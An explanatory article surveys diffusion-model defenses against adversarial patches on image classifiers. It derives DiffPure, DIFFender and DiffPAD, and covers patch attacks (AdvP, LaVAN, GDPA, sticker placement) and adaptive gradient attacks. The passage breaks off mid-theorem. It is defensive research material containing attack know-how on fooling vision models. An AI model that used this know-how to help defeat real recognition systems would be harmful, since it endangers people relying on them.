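# Diffusion-based defenses against adversarial patches, and how well they hold up under adaptive attack

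## What is an adversarial patch, and why use a diffusion model against it?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set to any values to make an image model give a wrong output. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital file, or print it as a sticker and put it in front of a camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) give the best-known example in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 labeled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

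Many proposed defenses clean up the image before it reaches the classifier. Since 2023 some of them have used a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic images. Two such defenses, DIFFender and DiffPAD, look for the patch and paint over it with content that fits the scene. Both papers report high accuracy on attacked images. It is harder to tell whether accuracy would stay high against an attacker who knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it, because a strong attack of this kind takes a great deal of computation.

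### The patched image

Let x be the clean image, δ the attacker's pixels, and A a mask, a grid of the same size as the image that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The patched image is then

x_adv = (1 − A) ⊙ x + A ⊙ δ

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPAD*, use this definition, and papers on patch attacks use close variants of it. Inside the patch nothing of the original image remains. Outside it, every pixel is exactly what it was.

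Most research on adversarial images deals with a different attacker, who may change every pixel but only faintly. A limit on the ℓp norm of the change, a measure of its overall size, keeps it faint. Under the ℓ∞ norm, for instance, the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value. A typical limit is 4/255, or four steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which people cannot see. But unlike someone using a sticker, this attacker has to control every pixel that the classifier receives, which is rarely practical with real objects and cameras.

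Four patch attacks recur in tests of the diffusion defenses, and they differ mainly in which part of the formula the attacker optimizes.

Brown and colleagues' method, AdvP, optimizes the pixels δ by training one patch over many random images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that it works in scenes the attacker has never seen. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) also optimizes δ, but as a purely digital attack. It puts visible noise on about 2% of the pixels (a 42 by 42 square in a 299 by 299 image), away from the main object. When Karmon and colleagues kept the noise within valid pixel values and placed it in the corner of unseen images, the classifier Inception V3 stopped predicting the original label in 78.9% of attempts.

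*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA; Li and Ji, 2021) optimizes a patch's position as well as its pattern. It trains a generator network that takes an image and outputs both. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, patches covering 1% of the pixels succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for LaVAN in the same test.

RHDE, the method in *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021), optimizes a sticker's placement without changing its pixels. It takes ordinary stickers and searches for the position and angle that would fool a face recognition system. The search is evolutionary, repeatedly recombining and mutating the best placements found so far. This stretches the usual definition of a patch, since the attacker doesn't design the pixels, but the attack looks innocent. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) goes further, with simple stickers placed at the same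 location on every street sign.

### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

RHDE is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker can only submit images and read the predicted labels and scores. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full access to the classifier and the defense, with one exception. If the defense makes random choices when it runs, the attacker knows the distribution they are drawn from but not how a particular draw will come out. This exception is important for diffusion models because they constantly draw random numbers.

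In an adaptive attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the defense and designs the attack to beat the defense and classifier together. Researchers now expect new defenses to be tested this way, but running such a test doesn't guarantee that a defense is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got past thirteen published defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and each attack needed tuning by hand.

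The usual tool for a white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method. The attacker starts from an image and computes the gradient of the loss L, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong about the true label y. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, which direction of change would raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step α that way, pulls the result back inside the allowed set of changes (the projection, Π), and repeats:

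x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) )

With an ℓ∞ limit, the projection step in PGD trims any pixel value that has moved too far from the original. With a patch, the attacker updates only the pixels under the mask and clips them to valid colors, which is close to what Karmon and colleagues do in LaVAN. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture applies only if the attacker has the right gradient, which for a defended classifier must be computed through the defense as well as the classifier.

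The score in all these tests is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under attack. Each figure is measured against a particular attack, and a better attack on the same system could lower it, so any reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, whereas an attacker has to find only one that does.

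### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. The version that most of the later work builds on comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They start from a clean image x_0, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, and spoil it gradually. At each of 1,000 steps they shrink the image very slightly and add a little Gaussian noise, meaning independent random draws from a bell curve, one for every pixel value. The amount of noise at step t has variance β_t, which rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Since Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, there is a shortcut to any step:

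x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a single draw of standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β_s) over all steps s up to t. The factor √ᾱ_t is the weight of the original image in the mixture. It starts near 1 and ends near 0, when the mixture is almost entirely noise.

The network learns the way back. In training, Ho and colleagues pick a random image, a random step and a random ε, mix them by the formula, and adjust the network so that its output ε_θ(x_t, t) comes as close as possible (in squared error) to the noise that went in. Once the network can predict the noise, one can turn the formula around and solve for the clean image:

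x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) / √ᾱ_t

This one-step estimate requires a single call to the network. It is blurry when there is a lot of noise, because many different clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and a network trained on squared error tends to predict something close to their average.

Sharp images take many steps. As *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) explains, each step of the standard sampler amounts to making the estimate x̂_0 and then drawing a slightly less noisy image x_(t−1) that is consistent with both x̂_0 and x_t. In one formula:

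x_(t−1) = ( x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z

The last term is noise z, of size σ_t, which the sampler draws anew at every step except the final one. The whole sequence of network calls is called the denoising chain. The full chain of 1,000 calls turns pure noise into a new image. A shorter chain can start from a partly noised photograph and produce an image that resembles the photograph. Because the added noise is random, two runs from the same starting point produce somewhat different images.

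### DiffPure: wash the whole image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) turned this into a defense called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. The defender chooses a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise), and uses the shortcut formula to mix noise into the suspect image up to that level. The denoising chain then runs from t* back to 0, and the result goes to an ordinary classifier. This method, known as diffusion purification, is appealing because no part of it depends on a particular attack. The diffusion model is trained only on clean images, and the classifier needs no retraining.

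Why should it remove an attack? Take the distribution of clean images and the distribution of attacked images, add the same amount of noise to both, and call the results p_t and q_t. Nie and colleagues prove that

∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) / ∂t ≤ 0

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they coincide. So the attacked images become steadily harder to tell from clean ones as the noise goes up. With enough noise the two are nearly the same, and a denoising chain that has learned to recover clean images should then recover a clean image.

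This theorem is weaker than it seems. A defender needs the attack to fade before the object in the picture does, but the theorem doesn't quantify how fast the two distributions converge. The same inequality would hold for photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, which also converge once both are pure noise. It holds for patched images too, as Fu and colleagues note.

A second theorem from Nie and colleagues puts a price on the noise. If the network's outputs stay within a fixed bound, then with high probability the purified image x̂ differs from the clean image x by at most

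‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where ε_a is the attacker's change, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t*. The second and third terms are the damage from noising and denoising, and they rise as t* rises. The first term is simply the size of the attack, and it stays put whatever t* is. So the bound does not show that purification removes the attack. It shows why one should use no more noise than necessary.

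For faint attacks, a little noise is enough. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.15 on ImageNet, and 0.075 or 0.1 in their main tests on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Even at these low levels, adding more noise reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 91.03% at t* = 0.075 to 89.02% at t* = 0.1. Robust accuracy rose with t* and then fell. In Nie and colleagues' tests, DiffPure at its best setting outperformed most rival defenses against ℓp attacks.

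### Why washing fails on patches

In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried the same treatment on patched images at four noise levels. The table lists their results beside the weights of image and noise in the mixture. The weights follow the schedule of Ho and colleagues; other diffusion models use somewhat different ones.

| Noise level t* | Weight of the image, √ᾱ | Weight of the noise, √(1 − ᾱ) | Result for Kang and colleagues |
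|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | Patch still there |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | Patch still there |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | about 1 | Structure of the scene lost |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | about 1 | Structure of the scene lost |

A rough calculation shows why noise that hides an ℓ∞ perturbation can leave a patch visible. On the scale from −1 to 1, an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 4/255 changes each pixel value by up to about 0.03. At t* = 0.15, that change shrinks to 0.028, and the added noise, with a typical size of 0.46, is about sixteen times larger. A patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 2, which shrinks only to about 1.8 at the same noise level and is still four times the noise. More noise, at t* = 0.5 for instance, does hide the change in a single pixel, but a patch covers hundreds or thousands of neighboring pixels, and a denoising network is good at recovering shapes of that size from noise.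 It has to be, because the objects in the scene are also shapes of that size, with no more contrast than the patch. Noise strong enough to remove the patch will therefore usually remove the objects too.

The first term of the error bound reflects the same difference. Changing every value in a 299-by-299 color image by the maximum of 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 8. A LaVAN-sized patch in one corner that changes each value it covers by one half produces a perturbation with a length of about 36.

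Kang and colleagues conclude that no noise level works, and *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the DIFFender paper, repeats the conclusion. The example images are weak evidence for such a general claim, because they cover only four noise levels and none between 0.5 and 0.7. But the measured accuracies are consistent with it. Inception V3 defended by DiffPure had a robust accuracy of only 10.5% under AdvP and 15.2% under LaVAN.

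Unlike a faint change to every pixel, a patch has the weakness of leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Fu and colleagues observe that all the remaining information about the true label in the patched image comes from this clean region, (1 − A) ⊙ x. A defender who knew the mask A could keep that region exactly as it is and have the diffusion model generate only the missing part, starting from pure noise if necessary. The defender would then not have to trade off removing the patch against preserving the scene. Diffusion models are good at filling in regions realistically, whereas earlier defenses that smoothed or filled in suspicious regions often left visible artifacts that hurt recognition.

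The defender does not know A, so the task splits into localization, which estimates the mask, and restoration, which repaints the area under it. Kang and colleagues noticed a way to localize the patch in an experiment of theirs that had failed. At a noise level of about 0.5, denoising recovered most of the scene well, but the patch region matched neither the clean image nor the original patch. Two denoised versions of the same picture also differed most in that region.

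## How does DIFFender find a patch and repaint it?

Kang and colleagues named this effect Adversarial Anomaly Perception and built DIFFender on it. The defense adds noise to a suspect image, makes several denoised versions, and treats the area where they differ most as the patch. It then repaints that area and passes the image to the classifier. Finding and repainting the patch both use Stable Diffusion, a publicly released diffusion model that generates images from a written prompt.

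### Why denoised versions disagree inside the patch

At a noise level of 0.5, the mixture contains more noise than image, so the network has to fill in much of the picture from what it learned in training. A small area in the middle of a blue sky is almost certainly more blue sky, so two runs with different noise will both produce it. Where many contents are plausible, the result depends more on the particular noise.

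For an ideally trained network, this dependence follows a simple formula. Let V be the variance of the clean values that a pixel could have had, given the noisy image. Changing the noise at that pixel by a small amount Δ then moves the one-step estimate there by about

( √ᾱ_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) ) · V · Δ

Disagreement between runs measures the network's uncertainty, so a patch will stand out if that uncertainty is higher there than in the rest of the scene.

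Kang and colleagues offer two reasons why this may happen. First, an optimized patch has an engineered texture that is far more complex than the noise in real photographs. Second, a patch can be out of place in its surroundings, even if its texture is simple. Attacks such as RHDE use ordinary stickers, and a cartoon sticker looks out of place on someone's forehead. In both cases, the patch lies outside the distribution of natural images on which the diffusion model was trained.

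As evidence, DIFFender shows difference maps for a few patched ImageNet images, with the largest values on the patch. The maps show that the effect exists, but they can't separate the two explanations. That would require varying a patch's texture while keeping its context fixed, and vice versa.

DIFFender's best results, against AdvP, fit the texture explanation. Wei and colleagues support the context explanation with photographs of faces on which DIFFender located the stickers accurately. But on ImageNet, DIFFender raised Inception V3's accuracy under RHDE only from 39.8% to 53.5%, versus from 0% to 88.3% under AdvP. Being out of place may therefore be a weaker signal than having a strange texture, although the stickers' irregular shapes could also explain the smaller gain. *Diffbias*, another patch defense, relies on a related effect, in which patches cause prediction errors during denoising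 that differ markedly from those on clean images.

Neither explanation involves the classifier. DIFFender detects content that is unusual for the diffusion model, whether or not it fools the classifier. It could flag a harmless sticker or a tangle of branches whose details are hard to predict. A patch that the diffusion model can reconstruct consistently would produce little disagreement, even if it completely misled the classifier.

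### From disagreement to a mask

Running a full denoising chain for every version would be slow, so DIFFender uses the one-step estimate x̂_0 instead. The estimate is blurry, but this hardly matters for localization, because it isn't the final image. Kang and colleagues found that two one-step estimates still differ most inside the patch.

The comparison takes place in a compressed version of the image. According to sd-legacy's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card*, which documents a public copy of the model, an encoder first shrinks the height and width by a factor of eight. A 512 by 512 pixel color image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each holding four numbers, one per channel. A square patch covering 5% of the image, the size used in most of the DIFFender tests, is about 14 cells wide on this grid.

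DIFFender adds noise at t* = 0.5 and makes one estimate with a prompt such as "adversarial" and another with empty text. Call these a and b. It takes the absolute difference between them in each cell, adds up the four channels, and averages the result over m repeats:

D = (1/m) · Σ_i Σ_c | a_c^(i) − b_c^(i) |

Here i indexes the repeats, c indexes the channels, and m is 3. DIFFender normalizes D to a common scale and then binarizes it, setting each cell to 1 if it reaches a threshold θ and to 0 otherwise. A patch can raise some values and lower others, and the absolute value keeps these changes from partly canceling.

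The first mask is usually a little ragged. DIFFender smooths it with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, and then dilates it to extend the marked area outward.

The table shows these steps applied to a row of eight cells with a patch on cells 4 to 6. The numbers are invented, including the threshold of 0.5 and the smoothing weights of ¼, ½ and ¼.

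| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference, repeat 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Difference, repeat 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Difference, repeat 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
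| Normalized to 0–1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Binarized | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Binarized again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dilated by one cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the first repeat alone, cell 2 would have had a normalized value of 0.6 and been wrongly included in the mask. Averaging the repeats prevents this error. Smoothing fills the hole at cell 5, where the two estimates agreed fairly well. Dilation then adds a cell on each side, making the final mask somewhat larger than the patch. Wei and colleagues do this on purpose, because the extra margin helps the repainted area blend in.

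Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize the need for repeats in *Supplementary Materials for DiffPAD*, arguing that a text prompt carries only limited information about the image, so DIFFender needs at least three samples per image to localize a patch robustly. The repeats add little running time, though, because a graphics processor can run all six network calls (two estimates in each of three repeats) in parallel.

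### What the word "adversarial" contributes

The mask step closely resembles *DiffEdit* (Couairon, Verbeek and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method for editing photographs that can change a horse into a zebra without the user having to draw around the animal. *DiffEdit* adds 50% noise to the photograph and has the network predict the noise twice, once with the text "zebra" and once with "horse." The predictions differ on the animal's body and hardly at all in the background. The method averages the differences over ten draws of noise, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and thresholds them at 0.5 to produce the mask.

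In DiffEdit both predictions start from the same noisy image x_t. When one turns them into clean images by the one-step formula, x_t cancels out, which leaves

a − b = −( √(1 − ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t ) · ( ε_θ(x_t, t, text 1) − ε_θ(x_t, t, text 2) )

So only the text can make a and b differ, and its effect is normally small. Couairon and colleagues estimated that adding a prompt changes the network's noise estimate by about 0.02, where the estimate itself has a length of up to 1. A large local difference is therefore informative when the text describes something visible, like stripes. "Adversarial" is a less obvious choice because it doesn't describe any particular look.

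The word in the prompt matters little. When Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender with empty prompts, its robust accuracy under AdvP was 76.4%, compared with 77.9% with the handwritten prompts. If a and b had started from the same noisy image, two empty prompts would have given a difference of zero and no mask. Apparently the two estimates start from separate draws of noise, and most of the signal comes from that noise rather than from the word. This agrees with the original observation that repeated denoising was enough to expose the patch.

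### Repainting the masked area

For restoration, DIFFender follows the inpainting procedure of Stable Diffusion. The ordinary network takes four input channels, which hold the noisy compressed image. The inpainting network takes five more, four for a compressed copy of the image with the masked area blanked out and one for the mask. The developers set the weights for the new channels to zero, so that the network initially behaved exactly as it had before, and then trained it for 440,000 steps to fill in areas covered by artificial masks. In a quarter of the training examples, the mask covered the whole image.

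The denoising chain starts from noise, and at every step the network receives the intact surroundings through the extra channels. The patch has no influence on the result if the mask covers all of it. Any strip of patch outside the mask remains in the image, and the network continues it as if it were part of the real scene, which is another reason to dilate the mask. But a mask that is much too large removes real evidence of what the picture shows, and the network then has to generate a replacement.

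DIFFender's handwritten prompt for this stage is "clean." It has to work for any picture, since a defender doesn't know in advance what the patch covers. According to sd-legacy, the developers made a similar choice when they tested the inpainting network, using one prompt about a "beautiful empty scene" for every image.

The same model card lists weaknesses that matter for a defender. The network cannot render legible text and may generate faces badly, so a patch over a road sign's lettering or someone's eyes is harder to repair than one on a lawn. The encoder and decoder also lose some detail, so even the unmasked part of an image comes back slightly changed unless the defender copies the original pixels back in.

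Most of the benefit to the classifier comes from removing the patch. When Wei and colleagues set the masked area to zero instead of repainting it, robust accuracy under AdvP fell by about four percentage points. Repainting helps most when the patch hides something important, because the surroundings may still show what was there.

Restoration takes longer than localization because DIFFender runs the full diffusion chain to remove every adversarial effect. The steps must run in order, since each needs the result of the one before. The length of the chain also affects an attacker who wants to compute gradients through the defense.

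A defender can save time by running restoration only when localization finds a patch. Suppose that the restoration chain takes 50 calls, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, and that one image in a hundred triggers it. Including the 6 calls for localization, the average is then 6.5 calls per image, compared with 56 if every image went through both stages. DiffPure runs its denoising chain on every image, and Wei and colleagues estimate that DIFFender is several times more efficient for this reason.

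The saving depends on recognizing clean images. If the defender normalizes each difference map separately, as DiffEdit does, the largest value is always 1, so even a clean image has a few marked cells. The defender therefore needs an extra rule to decide whether there is a patch, such as a minimum size for the mask or for the differences before normalization. A false alarm takes extra time and may also reduce accuracy, because the network repaints part of the real image. Inception V3 classified all the clean test images correctly without the defense, but misclassified 8.6% of them with DIFFender.

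### Tuning the prompts on eight images

Handwritten prompts need no training, but in difficult cases the masks are slightly inaccurate. Kang and colleagues therefore replace the words with numbers that they can optimize. Stable Diffusion splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector of 768 numbers. A vector doesn't have to correspond to a real word. DIFFender optimizes 16 such vectors for the localization prompt and another 16 for the restoration prompt, or 24,576 numbers in all, and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

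The training set is eight images attacked with AdvP. The defenders made the attacks themselves, so they have the clean image x and the true mask M for each image. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to minimize the sum of three losses.

The first compares the estimated mask M̂ with the true one:

L_CE = − Σ_i M_i · log M̂_i

Since M_i is zero outside the patch, only patch cells contribute to the loss. In the toy row, the normalized values on the patch were 0.8, 0.4 and 1, which gives a loss of 1.14. Raising the 0.4 to 0.8 would reduce the loss to 0.45. The values have to stay continuous at this stage, because rounding a patch cell to 0 would make the loss infinite.

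This loss alone doesn't penalize marking background as patch, so a mask covering the whole picture would reduce it to zero. The other losses make up for this by comparing the restored image x_r with the clean image x. One is the ℓ1 distance, |x_r − x|, the sum of the absolute differences in pixel values, which would be large if DIFFender repainted everything.

The third loss compares features, the values that a recognition network computes inside its layers. Two pictures can have similar pixels and still look different to a classifier, so Kang and colleagues also want the features to match:

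d = Σ_l ( 1 / (H_l · W_l) ) · Σ_(h,w) ‖ w_l ⊙ ( ŷ_r − ŷ_c ) ‖²

At each layer l, ŷ_r and ŷ_c are the normalized features of the restored and clean images at position (h, w). The vector w_l weights each feature channel, and dividing by the layer's height H_l and width W_l gives an average over positions.

The mask loss matters most of the three losses. Dropping it reduced robust accuracy under AdvP from 88.3% to 76.2%, about what DIFFender achieved without tuning, so most of the benefit of tuning seems to come from better masks.

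Eight images are very few for fitting 24,576 numbers, and all of them carry AdvP patches covering 5% of the picture. Even so, the tuned prompts also improved accuracy against LaVAN, GDPA and RHDE, which were not used in the tuning. This suggests that the prompts learned something patches have in common, not just what AdvP patches look like. Fu and colleagues still count prompt learning as a drawback of DIFFender because it brings new challenges.

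Tuning also shows that the defense does not completely block gradients. To tune the restoration prompt by gradient descent, the defenders must differentiate through at least part of the denoising chain to calculate how the restored image changes with the prompt. An attacker needs the same kind of calculation, but for the patch pixels instead of the prompt.

### Infrared images

Wei and colleagues extended DIFFender to infrared cameras, which record heat. Attackers can fool a pedestrian detector that uses these cameras by wearing pieces of insulating material, which appear as spots of the wrong temperature. Stable Diffusion was trained on few infrared images, so its repairs could add colored, visible-light content that doesn't belong in one.

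The main remedy is another learned vector that represents the infrared style. Wei and colleagues train it on ten infrared images with phrases such as "a picture in the style of" followed by the new token, then attach it to both prompts. They also add two losses to the tuning. One favors even temperatures while preserving detail, and the other gives extra weight to edges because infrared images have little texture.

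They tested the result on 128 images of pedestrians with YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 0.5.

| Defense | Failures on clean images | Adversarial Infrared Patches | Unified Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Original DIFFender | 42.2% | 47.7% | 24.2% |
| Infrared DIFFender | 7.0% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

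The original version stopped many attacks but made the detector miss 42.2% of pedestrians in images with no patch. The infrared token accounts for part of the improvement on these clean images. Without it, the detector still failed on 22.7% of them. This fell to 19.5% with the token only in the localization prompt, 14.8% with it only in the restoration prompt, and the table's 7.0% with it in both.

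The infrared results also show that DIFFender doesn't need a patch to have a complex texture. Adversarial Infrared Patches, the attack in the third column, optimizes the shape and position of the material and uses no intricate pattern. This only modestly supports the context explanation of why patches stand out, however, because the infrared version of DIFFender had eight attacked infrared images to learn from.

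## How do DiffPAD and later diffusion defenses differ from DIFFender?

DIFFender locates a patch by comparing several random reconstructions of the same image with each other. Most later defenses remove or hide part of the image's information, have a diffusion model rebuild the image, and compare the result with the original, because a patch should be harder to rebuild than the scene around it. DiffPAD removes fine detail from the whole image, while DISPATCH, a defense for object detectors, hides half of the image at a time.

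### Shrinking the image and restoring it

Fu and colleagues designed DiffPAD to use an existing diffusion model unchanged, without text prompts or repeated samples. DiffPAD first shrinks the image from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the old ones around it (bicubic interpolation). The diffusion model then restores the image to full size.

Much of the detail lost from a natural scene is predictable, since an edge in the small picture is probably an edge in the large one. A patch's engineered texture is much less predictable, so the model tends to replace it with something more natural. Fu and colleagues chose this method because compressing images was already known to weaken patch attacks, which suggested that patches are sensitive to changes in resolution.

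The restored picture has to match the small one, and DiffPAD enforces this at every step of the denoising chain. It replaces the network's clean-image estimate x̂_0 with a corrected one, x̃_0, which is the image x that minimizes

‖ y − S(x) ‖² + η_t · ‖ x − x̂_0 ‖²

Here y is the small image and S is the shrinking operation. The first term is small when x shrinks to y, and the second is small when x is close to the network's estimate. The weight η_t balances the two terms.

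Suppose that shrinking averaged each block of four pixels into one. If the network's estimate for a block is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.3. If the corresponding pixel in the small image is 0.5, the correction adds 0.2 to each pixel, giving 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The corrected block keeps the network's pattern but takes its average brightness from the small image.

With bicubic shrinking the blocks overlap, so the correction has to solve for all the pixels together. There is a closed-form solution, meaning a formula that gives the answer directly without a search. It works on the image's frequencies, because blurring an image amounts to simple multiplication there:

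x̃_0 = F⁻¹( (1/η_t) · [ d − F̄(k) ⊙_s ( (F(k)·d)↓_s / ( (F̄(k)·F(k))↓_s + η_t ) ) ] )

d = F̄(k)·F(y↑_s) + η_t·F(x̂_0)

F is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into frequencies, F⁻¹ is its inverse, and F̄ is its complex conjugate. k is the blurring pattern of the bicubic filter, and s is the scaling factor of 4. The arrow ↑_s enlarges the small image, ↓_s averages over blocks, and ⊙_s multiplies block by block. The term d combines the small image with the network's estimate, and the fraction accounts for the frequencies that shrinking mixes together.

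The weight is η_t = ᾱ_t·σ² / (1 − ᾱ_t), with σ set to 0.001. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, it is about 0.01 at the least noisy step and far smaller at the others, so the small image always dominates. DiffPAD can therefore start from pure noise without losing the scene. DiffPure and DIFFender instead have to choose a noise level t* that leaves enough of the scene visible.

However, the method can miss a patch made of broad, smooth areas of color. Shrinking the image by a factor of four destroys only fine detail, so such a patch would largely survive, and the restored image would look much like the original.

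### From restoration error to a square mask

The restored picture is too blurry to give to the classifier. When Fu and colleagues classified it directly, accuracy under attack was about 9 to 13 percentage points lower than with the full defense. DiffPAD therefore uses the picture only to find the patch, by taking the difference between the restored and original values at every pixel.

It then needs a threshold for how large an error must be to count as part of a patch. DiffPAD sets this separately for each image, from the mean squared error (MSE) between the two pictures:

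τ = μ · MSE + ν, with μ = 0.066 and ν = 14.90

Fu and colleagues don't give units, but the numbers make sense for pixel values from 0 to 255. An image with an MSE of 200 would have a threshold of 28.1, and one with an MSE of 400 would have a threshold of 41.3. The number of pixels above the threshold is the estimated patch area.

The rule comes from experiments on ImageNet pictures with patches covering 3%, 5% or 7% of the image. For each picture, Fu and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave the correct area. These thresholds lay close to a straight line when plotted against the MSE.

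DiffPAD finds the patch's position by sliding a square window of the estimated area across the image. For a patch covering 5% of a 256 by 256 image, or about 3,277 pixels, the window would be 57 pixels wide. At each position, DiffPAD counts the pixels in the window with an error above 9, a fixed threshold that only removes faint background errors. It places the mask where the count is highest.

If an image's restoration error is below 62, DiffPAD treats it as clean and doesn't repaint anything. Assuming this figure is also an MSE on the 0 to 255 scale, it corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels. Some clean images exceed the cutoff. Fu and colleagues show three in which DiffPAD wrongly detected a small patch, although repainting the area left the picture almost unchanged.

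They score localization by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the mask and the true patch divided by the total area they cover. Mean IoU (mIoU) ranged from 80.4% to 86.7% across two attacks, two classifiers and three patch sizes.

Masks with similar scores in this range can differ in whether they cover the whole patch. If the patch is 57 pixels wide and a mask of the same size is five pixels too far to one side, the score is 84%, but a strip of the patch remains in the picture. A mask 62 pixels wide that covers the whole patch also scores about 84%. DIFFender enlarges its mask to avoid leaving part of the patch behind, but DiffPAD's published procedure has no similar step.

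The localization test also closely resembles the experiment behind the threshold rule. Both used AdvP and LaVAN patches in the same three sizes, with ConvNeXt and Swin-V2 as the classifiers. The scores show that the rule works under the conditions for which Fu and colleagues tuned it. They kept the same settings for a face recognition task, using a diffusion model trained on faces, but their evidence there is a few successful restorations, with no localization score.

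DiffPAD also assumes that there is one patch and that a square can enclose it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail for irregular shapes such as adversarial eyeglasses. For example, the 57-pixel square has nearly the same area as a 20-by-160-pixel strip but could cover only about a third of it. With two separate 40-by-40-pixel patches, DiffPAD would add their areas and place a single window, which could miss one patch completely.

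### Repainting the square

DiffPAD repaints the masked area with the same diffusion model and a simpler correction:

x̃_0 = ( M ⊙ y + η_t · x̂_0 ) / ( M + η_t )

In this formula, y is the image with the patch blanked out, and M is the inverse of the mask A, with 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to repaint. Where M is 0, the formula reduces to x̂_0, so the network fills in the pixel freely. Where M is 1, the result is almost exactly y. For example, when η_t is 0.01, the original pixel has a weight of 99%.

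The repainted images were closer to the clean originals than the attacked images were, with a mean squared error three to four times lower. Repainting was less important for classification, since leaving the area masked lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points in most tests.

Each of DiffPAD's two stages takes 20 network calls, because the sampler skips most of the noise levels. On 256 by 256 images, DiffPAD took 2.45 seconds on average, compared with 8.59 seconds for DiffPure. The shorter chain can explain nearly all the difference. At the ImageNet setting of t* = 0.15, a DiffPure chain with 1,000 noise levels would take 150 calls. DiffPAD's 40 calls are 27% of that, and its running time was 29% of DiffPure's. SAC and Jedi, two patch defenses that don't use diffusion, took about 0.3 seconds.

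Fu and colleagues did not time DIFFender, whose code was not public. They argue that DiffPAD is more efficient because it generates two images, whereas DIFFender generates at least four. But DIFFender could be faster on a clean image, because its six localization calls can run in parallel, while DiffPAD's 20 must run one after another.

### What DiffPAD's theorem proves

Fu and colleagues support the link between restoration error and patch size with a theorem, which they adapted from the error bound of Nie and colleagues for DiffPure. Let x̂_a be the patched image after diffusion and x the clean image. If the network's outputs stay within a fixed bound, then with probability at least 1 − ξ,

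‖ x̂_a − x ‖ ≤ ε·|A| + γ·C_ε + √(e^γ − 1) · C_ξ

Here |A| is the number of pixels in the patch, ε limits how much the patch changes them, and C_ε is a constant. The total amount of noise is γ, the integral of β_t from 0 to T. The last constant depends on d, the number of values in the image:

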